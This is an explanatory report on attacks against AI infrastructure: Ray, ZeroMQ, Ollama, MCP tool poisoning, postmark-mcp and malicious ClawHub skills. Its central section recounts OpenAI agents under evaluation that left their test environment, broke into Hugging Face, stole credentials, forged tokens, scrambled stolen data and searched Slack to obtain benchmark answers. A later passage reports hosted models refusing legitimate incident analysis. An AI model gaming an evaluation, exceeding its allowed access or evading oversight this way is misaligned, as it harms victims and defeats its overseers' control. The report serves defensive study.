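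Because these were honeypots, the attacks show that criminals were searching for vulnerable servers, but not that they found any real ones. Six addresses is a small number, and perhaps only two or three people used them. But one person with a scanning tool can try thousands of servers in a night, and the shop's server would have looked the same as a honeypot.

Among flaws with public demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 occurred within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure covers all kinds of software but excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so it doesn't show what share of flaws attackers exploit that quickly. It also excludes flaws without public demonstration code, and CVE-2026-33017 had none when the first attacks began.

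Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a fix, according to Sysdig. A small team might be faster, but it can't count on installing every fix overnight. Keeping the server off the public internet is more dependable, since it also protects against flaws that nobody has announced yet.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray is a program that spreads Python work, such as training a model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Users submit jobs through its dashboard. Until November 2025 the free version had no login, so anyone who could connect to the dashboard could run code on the cluster.

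Security researchers reported in 2023 that Ray let people run code without logging in, a flaw listed as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's developer, the American company Anyscale, disagreed that it was a vulnerability. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that Ray is meant to run the code submitted to it, and that users should keep untrusted machines away from the whole cluster. The company had avoided adding a login for fear that users would rely on it and neglect to isolate their clusters. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add a login in a future release.

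Attackers had begun exploiting exposed clusters by late 2023. Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running applications, described the campaign in March 2024 and called it ShadowRay. The company said the attackers had compromised thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials.

A second campaign was under way in November 2025. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, the attackers needed little more than Ray's normal features:

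1. They sent a small job to many internet addresses. Any Ray server that ran it contacted a server the attackers were watching and so identified itself as vulnerable.
2. They submitted another job, which asked Ray for a list of the machines in the cluster and then ran malware on each of them.
3. If a job failed, they read the error message on Ray's dashboard and corrected their code.
4. They used the hijacked clusters to look for more Ray servers.

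The malware mined cryptocurrency and shut down rival miners. The attackers often set it to use about 60% of a cluster's processors, presumably because the owners would notice if their own work stopped completely. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers could reach 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. When GitHub closed the account they were using to distribute the malware, they opened another within two hours.

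Lumelsky and Elbaz agree that Ray's design is safe on a closed network. But many users ignore the warning or never see it, and because Anyscale decided not to treat the missing login as a flaw, those users had no fixed version to install. They could update Ray regularly and remain exposed. The US government's National Vulnerability Database still labels the flaw "Disputed" (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*), and tools that look for outdated software have no fixed version to compare against.

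Anyscale was right that a missing login differs from a programming mistake, and Ray's documentation did tell people to isolate their clusters. But the argument depends on users being able to keep strangers from reaching Ray, and a later flaw showed how hard that can be even on a laptop. If one of the shop's developers runs Ray on a laptop that accepts no outside connections and then opens a malicious web page, the page can try to send Ray a job through the browser, which runs on the same laptop.

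Ray tried to prevent this by rejecting any request whose identifying text showed that it came from a browser. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that this wasn't enough because Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let a page's script change that text. Browsers also normally stop one website from communicating freely with another, but an attacker can change the internet address behind a domain name so that the browser treats the local Ray server as part of the malicious site. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. CISA added it to the list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it.

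Version 2.52.0 also introduced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Each cluster has a secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described network isolation alone as "not ideal" for shared or cloud-hosted clusters. By August 2026, Saglam was calling isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", which is close to what the critics had argued.

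At first, users had to turn the login on themselves. The security company VulnCheck recorded this default as a new vulnerability, but the organisation that oversees such records had the entry withdrawn because it conflicted with the vendor's security model and overlapped with the 2023 entry, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). According to the documentation for Ray 2.59, a script that starts Ray on a developer's own machine now gets a token automatically, but a person who starts a cluster by hand without having created a token gets only a warning. From version 2.61, Ray is due to refuse to start a cluster without a token unless the user has explicitly turned the login off. Clusters running older versions will stay open until somebody updates or isolates them.

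The people behind the second Ray campaign may also have carried out the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, traced both to TeamPCP. Hijacked Ray clusters connected to a server whose IP address was also used to log in to the GitLab accounts distributing the malware. Hijacked clusters also contacted a domain that TeamPCP later listed as its official website. This is good evidence of a connection, but Lumelsky and Elbaz can't tell whether it was one group under two names, two groups that shared operators or two groups working closely together. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* separately describes TeamPCP attacking exposed Ray dashboards and several other kinds of server around December 2025.

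If the connection is right, the group moved from breaking into servers one at a time to poisoning packages that thousands of companies install. Both methods gave it credentials from machines that run AI software.

### A flaw that spread by copying

A large language model may need several processors, so a model server often consists of several programs that send each other messages. Many servers use the ZeroMQ messaging library, whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, which can run code during loading. An outsider who can connect to one of these internal channels can take over the machine with a single malicious message. A team that chose safetensors files for safety would still be vulnerable, because the attack doesn't depend on the model's format.

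Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company first found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in servers from several other organisations. The flaw spread because developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular model server, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and vLLM, another popular server, had the same flaw. Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both.

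Copied code is a supply-chain problem that doesn't show up in a list of dependencies. If SGLang had installed the messaging code as a package, it could have received a fix in the next update. Because the code was copied, somebody has to notice that the original has changed and make the same fix by hand.

The projects repaired the flaw in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that contains only data, and Modular chose another data-only format. vLLM moved its users to a newer engine without the vulnerable design. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM began requiring each message to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. An attacker who obtains the key could presumably still send a harmful message, so this protects less than replacing pickle does. Oligo Security considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and reported that Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project,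 remained vulnerable.

The company demonstrated attacks on the NVIDIA and Modular servers but did not report any by criminals. It also listed many organisations that, according to SGLang's own project page, use SGLang, including xAI and LinkedIn. An organisation on that list was not necessarily exposed, since an attacker would also need to be able to connect to the internal channel.

### How Ollama could leak its memory

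Some serious flaws expose data without letting an attacker run code. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, had a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that could reveal other people's conversations and keys. *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026), by the data-security company Cyera, explains how it worked.

Ollama can take an uploaded GGUF file and quantise the model in it. The file states how large each tensor is, and Ollama relied on this without comparing it with the amount of data actually supplied. An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

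1. Upload a GGUF file that claims to contain a much larger tensor than it does.
2. Ask Ollama to make a new model from the file. When the real data runs out, Ollama continues reading whatever comes next in its memory and writes that into the new model.
3. Use Ollama's normal sharing feature to send the new model to a server the attacker controls.

The attacker would then have a file with pieces of Ollama's memory in place of some of the weights. Those pieces could include customers' messages, a company's instructions to its model, and environment variables containing keys. The attacker couldn't choose what to steal, so one attempt might produce nothing useful, but they could try again, and none of the three steps required a login.

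The fix compares the stated size with the real one before Ollama starts reading. It was available from 25 February in version 0.17.1, about ten weeks before Cyera publicised the flaw (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Cyera reported no attacks, though reading memory this way might leave few traces.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, and other computers can reach it when somebody changes a well-known setting. Cyera's advisory states that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, contradicts this. A developer who installed Ollama on a laptop and kept the default setting was not exposed to a direct attack from the internet.

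### What counts of exposed servers prove

Reports about these flaws nearly always cite a large number of exposed servers. Researchers get this number from search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which regularly scan internet addresses and record the responses.

| Software | When | Reachable from the internet | What the count leaves unknown |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Langflow (Sunkavally) | April 2025 | More than 500 | How many had version 1.3.0 |
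| Ray (Lumelsky and Elbaz) | November 2025 | More than 200,000 | How many were honeypots |
| ZeroMQ channels (Oligo Security) | 2025 | Thousands | How many belonged to AI servers or used pickle |
| Ollama (Cyera) | May 2026 | About 300,000 | How many had the February fix |

The counts show that many people have exposed this software to the internet. An attacker could use the same search engines to find targets in minutes. But a server that answers may require a login or run a patched version, and it may contain nothing of value. The count of ZeroMQ channels is especially hard to interpret because ZeroMQ is a general messaging library, and the response that identifies it doesn't show how the program behind it unpacks messages. A scan that tests something specific, such as Wiz's check of the logins on LiteLLM servers, is more useful.

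The counts of Ray servers are also hard to interpret. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the total as 230,000 in one place and over 200,000 in another, and compare it with "the few thousand" they saw in 2024. But a caption in the same article describes a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 in 2024. They also note that some of the servers are honeypots, and part of the growth could come from researchers setting up more of these after a well-publicised campaign.

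Counts can also understate the danger. They leave out servers on company networks, which an intruder could attack after getting in some other way, and a cluster of a thousand machines may appear as one server.

GitHub stars are a much poorer measure, because people can star a project without installing it. Sysdig nevertheless wrote that Langflow's 145,000 stars "translate to a large number of exposed instances". When Sunkavally counted a little over 500 exposed Langflow servers, the project already had more than 50,000 stars. Even if all those servers were vulnerable, there was only about one for every hundred stars.

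### What an attacker can do with a model server

An attacker who hijacks a model server gains its computing power and can also read users' messages. When a company runs its own model, every customer's message reaches the server in readable form, because the model can't process encrypted text. The attacker can record the messages and the answers without altering either. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers in the second Ray campaign could see users' requests as well as companies' private models and code.

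An attacker who controls the server can also replace the model. The shop's software requests a model by name, perhaps "support-agent", and the server loads whatever files it has stored under that name. If the attacker swaps those files, the software will still receive answers, so nothing will appear to have broken. A hash check from when the team first downloaded the model won't reveal the swap unless somebody repeats it.

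The replacement could be the same model with an extra instruction in its chat template, such as one to send refunds to a particular account, so the attacker doesn't need a specially trained model. If the model controls an agent, the attacker can also use it to choose the agent's tool calls, and so reach the mailbox or order database even if the model server has no password for either.

On some servers, this doesn't require a flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that Ollama's functions for creating and sharing models have no built-in login. If the shop's Ollama server is open to the internet, a stranger may be able to create a model under a name the shop already uses, or send a copy of the shop's private model elsewhere. The February fix stops the memory leak but doesn't add a login to these functions.

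Model replacement is a realistic danger, but the documented attacks on Langflow and Ray were mostly for cryptocurrency mining, botnets and credential theft. Criminals can start mining on any hijacked server within minutes. To profit from a changed model, they have to learn what the victim uses it for, which makes sense only for a chosen target. A changed model is also harder to discover than mining, which slows the machine down, so the lack of incident reports is weaker evidence that replacement is rare.

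Selling access is simpler. An attacker can copy the API keys for commercial models from a workflow builder and resell them, as in the LLMjacking cases, or let paying customers send requests to the victim's own model. A victim whose keys are stolen eventually gets a large bill from the model provider, but a company that runs a model on its own hardware gets no such bill and may notice only that applications using the model, such as a support agent, have become slow.

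## How a malicious dataset led into Hugging Face's systems

A model hub exists to accept files from strangers, so its operators can't protect it by keeping strangers from connecting, as they could with a workflow builder or a Ray cluster. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had left their test environment got into Hugging Face's internal systems by publishing a malicious dataset. About a day later, they had administrator access to parts of those systems. The models were being evaluated as agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the answers.

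The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the best-documented failure of an AI data pipeline. Hugging Face published a first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August. Both companies have reputations to protect, but some of their independent findings agree. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

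### Why a hub opens uploaded datasets

A dataset's page on Hugging Face usually shows the first few rows as a table, so visitors can preview the data before downloading it. To produce the table, one of Hugging Face's own machines has to open the file. Programs called workers do this automatically, and they also convert datasets into other formats. With so many uploads, it would be impractical for an employee to look at each one first.

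Datasets come in many formats and often consist of several files, so the publisher can supply a configuration that specifies which files the worker should read and how to interpret them. This means the worker follows instructions from an untrusted party. Hugging Face's workers did so inside the company's production systems, with passwords and tokens in their environment variables and a connection to the internal network.

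### How a dataset made a worker read its own files

The first attack used HDF5, a file format for large tables of numbers. An HDF5 file can give the location of another file that holds its numbers, a feature called external raw storage. Researchers might use this to keep a small description separate from a very large recording.

On 10 July the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset, and each token allowed them to publish files. At 04:35 UTC the next morning, a Saturday, they uploaded an HDF5 file that pointed to a file on the worker's own disk. Three minutes later they requested the preview. The worker opened the local file and returned its contents through Hugging Face's public interface as the first rows of the dataset. This exposed the worker's environment variables, including live credentials. The agents used the same method to copy the worker's source code,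 which probably helped them find the next flaw.

No hostile code had run at this point. Heber (2026), who directs the organisation that maintains HDF5, stressed that the feature had worked as documented and that nobody had compromised the HDF5 library. This describes the attack fairly, but OpenAI later reported that an agent had used a second HDF5 technique to make a worker return nearby pieces of its memory. That technique resembles the Ollama leak and can't be explained as a documented feature.

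### How a dataset made a worker run code

The agents' next method used an index file, which lists pieces of other files so that a program can read them as one dataset. For each piece, the index gives a starting position, which should be a number. But Hugging Face's loader also accepted a template there and evaluated it with Jinja2, a common template engine. The loader ran the engine without a sandbox, so a template could reach the rest of Python and run operating-system commands. The llama-cpp-python package had much the same flaw in its handling of chat templates in 2024.

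At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, almost eleven and a half hours after the first credentials leaked, an agent used this flaw to run a command on a worker for the first time. By the end of the intrusion, agents had run code on 41 workers.

Hugging Face checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones, which was meant to restrict what datasets could make a worker fetch. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), both attacks avoided this check because they made the worker act on local resources. A longer or stricter list would not have stopped them, because the HDF5 file gave a location on the disk rather than a web address, and the template took effect while the loader was still calculating a position in a file.

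### From one worker to several clusters

Control of one worker should have been a limited problem, since its job was only to read datasets. However, trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that nearly every later step used credentials or permissions that Hugging Face's systems were set up to accept. The main route had four steps:

1. The agents asked the cloud provider's metadata service for credentials. This service supplies temporary credentials to programs on a rented machine, and the workers could reach it. The agents could then act as the machine itself.
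2. They used a documented Kubernetes function to request tokens belonging to another program on the machine.
3. The new tokens allowed them to create containers anywhere in the cluster. They created one with access to the host machine's disk and took full control of the machine.
4. They read the cluster's stored secrets and found a credential for a connector, a service for managing access to several clusters. Because of a configuration error, its account belonged to the administrators' group, and more than one cluster accepted the same credential.

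Another agent repeated the template attack on a different worker and also obtained the machine's credentials, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The agents on the main route got further because they found a second identity with more powerful permissions.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator or host-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They reached that level of access about a day after the first credentials leaked. If someone had noticed the strange "rows" in the preview that Saturday morning and replaced the exposed credentials, the agents would have lost some of their access, but the template flaw would have remained.

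How much the agents controlled is less clear. The connector listed about 54 destinations, but that doesn't show that the agents broke into each one. OpenAI's report confirms that they had administrator-level access to one connected cluster, a highly privileged container in another, and full control of at least one production machine. ZenML's statement that the shared credential gave administrator rights across Hugging Face's "entire internal infrastructure" goes further than those findings.

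The agents also used datasets to control the machines they had hijacked. A small program on each worker checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. The credential stealer that JFrog found in November used the site in a similar way.

### What the agents accessed

Delinea, a company that sells credential protection, reports in *Every credential was a read* that the agents logged in to an internal database six minutes after taking control of a machine. The database belonged to the service that processes datasets, and its password never expired and was stored in an environment variable. Hugging Face found no changes from the hijacked machines in the audit log and no bulk copying in its network records.

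The agents also used other stolen credentials to access systems unrelated to datasets. Tailscale, which makes the software for Hugging Face's private network, confirmed that an agent had used a Tailscale key. The agents connected an outside machine to that network and downloaded four private code repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation of traces the agents left in public, reports that they also searched Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about their evaluation.

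They also found a key for signing access tokens. A stolen token eventually expires, but someone with the signing key can keep making new ones. The agents used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file connected with CyberGym, another hacking test.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents also read technical records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site).

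The first notice contained much less of this information. Hugging Face published it only three days after the intrusion ended, before it knew who was responsible. Elastic, a security-software company, notes that the later timeline also clarified the entry point.

| | First notice, 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Two flaws, both described as running code | One flaw exposed local files and the other ran code |
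| Intruder | AI agents using an unknown model | Agents using two OpenAI models |
| Customer content | Investigation still under way | Five datasets related to hacking tests |
| Private source code | Not mentioned | Four repositories downloaded |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | Still no evidence of tampering |
| Published packages and container images | Clean | Files matched their expected fingerprints |

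noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI's later report, however, describes an attempt to change source code that had no lasting effect. Agents altered a private repository, proposed merging their change, and got the build pipeline to run a small program that sent out a network signal. Somebody then closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release.

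### How Hugging Face noticed

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems recorded signs of the intrusion. The language model the company uses to sort security alerts connected these signs and identified an attack. But it rated the attack's severity too low and didn't alert the staff on call, according to ZenML. Most of the damage happened over a weekend, when fewer people were likely to be watching.

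Once the security team got involved, it shut down the part of the service that read dataset configurations, and it cut off internal network access. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about two and a half days after the first file leak. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Investigators combined Hugging Face's own logs with records from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They recovered 17,613 actions, beginning at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Most of these led nowhere, and not all were attacks on Hugging Face, since noze's daily figures put 4,914 of them on 9 and 10 July, before any worker had leaked its credentials. Another 7,677, or 44% of the total, took place on 11 July. The investigators may not have recovered every action.

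The agents had compressed, split and scrambled much of the data they stole. Investigators found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets with an ordinary search of the logs. They found the rest after working out the scrambling method and recovering its key, which had leaked into the logs. A company that stopped after the first search might have left most of the stolen passwords working.

### When the hosted models refused to help

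Reading so many records by hand would have been very slow, so Hugging Face turned to language models. It first tried leading commercial models, which ZenML identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards treated a request to explain an exploit as an attempt to use one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own servers. The model helped decode the hidden data, rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also let the company avoid sending logs full of credentials to an outside provider.

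The attackers were OpenAI's own models, whose safeguards OpenAI had deliberately reduced to measure what they could do. They therefore had fewer restrictions than the models available to the people investigating them. In its first notice, Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one.

Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards. A provider can't easily tell whether attack logs come from a victim or from someone who wants to improve an exploit. Providers could approve security teams in advance, but this wouldn't help a small company that hadn't applied before it discovered a break-in. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own machines. This is reasonable for a company that already owns suitable hardware. The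 online shop would probably be better off with a security firm it can call.

### What a data loader should refuse to do

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the workers would have opened a criminal's dataset in the same way, and a criminal with the same access would have had more reason to steal customers' private data or tamper with a popular model. Hugging Face believes a capable human could have found and used these flaws too. Willison (2026) says in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the main difference is speed, because AI agents can try many more routes and quickly replace the ones that fail.

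Hugging Face closed the two known routes by removing the template feature from dataset configurations and changing how its workers handle external references in HDF5 files. Heber recommends that any program that opens HDF5 files from strangers reject references to outside data unless it needs them. The same caution should apply to links between files and to plugins the format can load. A program that only inspects a file can list such references without following them.

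Another undiscovered flaw in the loader would be much less useful to an attacker if the loader could read only the uploaded dataset. Hugging Face had little reason to keep powerful credentials on the workers that processed strangers' files. The company has now blocked those workers' access to the metadata service, which removes one of the steps to the rest of the cluster.

A malicious reference to a local file is most dangerous when the attacker can see what the program read. If one of the shop's developers opened the same HDF5 file on a laptop, the laptop's secrets might end up in the training data, but they wouldn't automatically reach the attacker. If the shop instead let customers upload files and its support agent replied with a summary, an attacker could upload a file that made the shop's software read its own settings, and the reply could include the shop's passwords.

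## Fake and malicious tools for AI agents

Agents send data to their tools as part of their normal work, so a tool's developer often doesn't need to trick them into giving it up, the way OpenAI's agents had to trick Hugging Face's workers. For example, the shop's email tool receives every reply the support agent writes.

### How an agent uses an MCP server

The support agent answers a customer through an MCP server in five steps, and a dishonest author can interfere at any of them.

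1. The team installs the server. If it runs on the team's own machine, a malicious server can steal files and credentials before the model has used it. If another company hosts the server, the team only enters a web address. The host doesn't get access to the team's files, but it can change the server's code at any time without the team installing anything.
2. The agent software asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs, such as a recipient and a subject. The author can exaggerate what a tool does, or hide instructions to the model in the description, which researchers call tool poisoning. The model usually reads the descriptions of all its tools together, so instructions from one server can affect how it uses another.
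3. The model chooses a tool and writes the tool call. The server normally sees only the calls to its own tools, whereas an API router can see the whole conversation. But the author can ask for more than the tool needs, for example by adding an input called "summary of the conversation so far", and the model may well fill it in.
4. The server carries out the call. Its code can copy the email, change the text, send it to someone else, or do nothing.
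5. The server returns a result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next. The author can make the server report a delivery that never happened, invent an order number, or add new instructions for the model.

The model has no good way to detect any of this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that a model reads a tool's description but can't inspect its code, and that MCP has no built-in check that the two agree. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Agent Smith in Action* that the protocol leaves most security measures, including input checks and limits on what a tool may do, to each server's developers.

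### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had never published its own server on npm, so there was no official package there to compare with the copy.

Koi, the company that exposed Urban VPN Proxy, counted 15 harmless versions of postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of outgoing messages, so the developer received a copy without the other recipients seeing it. Koi says this affected every email, but in the code that Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces, the line appears only in the tool for ordinary emails and not in the one for emails based on a stored template.

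If the shop had used this package, its agent would have called the tool with a customer's address, a subject and some text. The server would have added the hidden recipient and passed the message to the real Postmark service, using the shop's token. Postmark would then have delivered the email to the customer as usual and sent a copy to the attacker. The server's reply to the model correctly gave the message's ID, recipient and subject, but left out the copy.

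Several common precautions would have missed the theft. A firewall that allowed the server to contact only Postmark would have let the message through, because Postmark delivered the stolen copy. If the team had approved each tool call by hand, it would have seen only the customer's address, because the server added the second address afterwards. The best evidence was in the shop's email logs, and Postmark and Snyk told users to check their own.

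The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version of the package to 17 September, two days after the first upload. Fifteen versions with small edits appeared in those two days, which gave users almost no time to judge the package. Koi nevertheless presented the case as a betrayal of trust built up over a long time. It warned that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it turns malicious, and said the package had become part of developers' daily work. The long timeline doesn't fit this package, but the warning about updates still holds.

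The package was gone from npm by 25 September. Koi says the developer did not answer its request for an explanation and then deleted the package. The deletion stopped new installations, but existing copies would have kept sending emails to the attacker until their users removed them.

Koi based its estimate of the damage on 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that 20% of these were in active use and treated each as a separate organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, so 3,000 to 15,000 emails would be stolen daily. Koi admitted it could only "guestimate" the impact, but its post also refers to "1,500 users", as if every download were a person.

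The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads of the package, including its harmless versions. Many of these were probably automatic, since mirrors and security scanners fetch new npm packages and this one had more than 15 versions in three days. Koi gives no evidence for the 20% figure, and neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected organisation. The number of affected organisations could be 300 or only a handful.

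### Skills and the ClawHub campaign

Agents can also gain new abilities from skills. A skill is a folder containing written instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and other material. The shop might install one for handling refunds. According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, an agent first sees only a short summary of each skill and loads the full instructions when it needs them.

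An MCP server runs as a separate program, but a skill works through the agent and has whatever access the agent has. Unit 42 warns that installing a malicious skill can therefore give the skill's author control of the agent's accounts and files. The skill may not need to contain any code, because an agent that can run commands may follow the skill's written instructions.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, suddenly became popular in early 2026, which gave attackers many people to target with malicious skills. Users connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps, and get skills for it from a public registry called ClawHub. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

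In early February, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. The company attributed 335 of them to one campaign it named ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov of Koi did the audit with an OpenClaw agent called Alex, and the report is written in Alex's voice.

The campaign's skills had ordinary names and professional-looking documentation. Many were advertised as tools for cryptocurrency, and others as tools for summarising YouTube videos or connecting to Google's office software. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 were advertised as tools for keeping the user's software up to date.

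According to the instructions, the skill wouldn't work until the user installed a "prerequisite". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive containing a trojan that could record keystrokes. The instructions included the password, so a person could open the archive, but an automatic antivirus scan couldn't. Mac users had to copy a command from another website into the terminal. The command installed AMOS, the infostealer that attackers also spread through shared ChatGPT conversations. Unit 42 notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed AMOS on the marketplace.

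These instructions could work on an agent as well as a person. In the report, Alex says, "When a skill tells you to install a prerequisite, you do it." An agent with terminal access could run the command without its user reading it. But Koi doesn't say how many people or agents ran it, and the Mac instructions were written for a person to follow.

The six skills outside the main campaign show why reading the installation instructions isn't enough. Two could search a prediction market, but a line deep in the working code gave an attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's settings file, which can contain keys, to an outside website. The remaining three asked users to install a fake login program.

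### How many skills are malicious

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, though their share of all skills on the site had fallen. A larger study of two other registries found a much smaller share.

| Registry | Date in 2026 | Skills checked | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ClawHub | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
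| ClawHub | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The last row comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 that matched. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was an email skill that secretly sent a copy of every message to an attacker, as postmark-mcp did.

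In a test on 300 labelled skills, 99.6% of those this method flagged as malicious were malicious. But it can miss many others, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. In a sample of the suspicious skills that the researchers hadn't confirmed as malicious, 93% contained triggers that had never activated. So 157 is a minimum, and the true number could be many times higher, though the researchers don't say how many of those triggers would have done harm.

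Counts also depend heavily on a few busy attackers. One attacker published 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. VPN Central reports that 12 accounts uploaded 1,184 malicious packages to ClawHub, 677 of them from one account. That count apparently comes from the Chinese security company Antiy and refers to 5 February. It would have been more than 40% of the skills Koi had just examined, and it probably includes deleted or repeated uploads.

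Other published figures are higher still, partly because they measure different things. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate that 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) mentions reports of up to 47%, but that figure combines malicious skills with those that have unintended security problems, such as a password left in a script.

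### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub first responded to the campaign by adding a button for reporting skills, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). The button helps only after someone notices a problem, and few users review what they install. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that 78% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had no stars or comments.

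By then ClawHub was showing results from three automated scanners on nearly every skill. One uses a language model, one searches the files for suspicious patterns, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. The scanners were an improvement on the reporting button, but they gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

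To check the scanners' accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers marked a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human attention, even if it wasn't malicious. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills they marked, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. The reviewers would also have marked about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages apply to a pool of 276 older skills whose exact files the researchers could still obtain, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

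The language-model scanner's warnings were also hard to act on. It labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious", about a third of the registry, and only one "malicious". Many useful skills need to run commands or use the internet, so a scanner that treats those abilities as suspicious will flag many skills written by honest authors.

*AgentTrap* (2026) tested scanners on 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills. VirusTotal detected none of the malicious ones, which is unsurprising if the harmful part is written in plain English. A language model that reviewed the skill files caught 80 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones. This was the best result in the comparison, but the researchers built both the reviewer and the test. At the same false-alarm rate, the reviewer would wrongly flag about 2,600 skills in a registry the size of ClawHub.

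While ClawHub was adding scanners, it became harder for outsiders to check. Its public archive of skill files went offline between March and June, and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments. Researchers can still download the current skills but have lost an easy way to see what a skill contained before its author changed it.

### Errors and flaws in MCP servers

The large studies of MCP servers mostly measure mistakes, so their totals are not counts of malicious tools. Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one.

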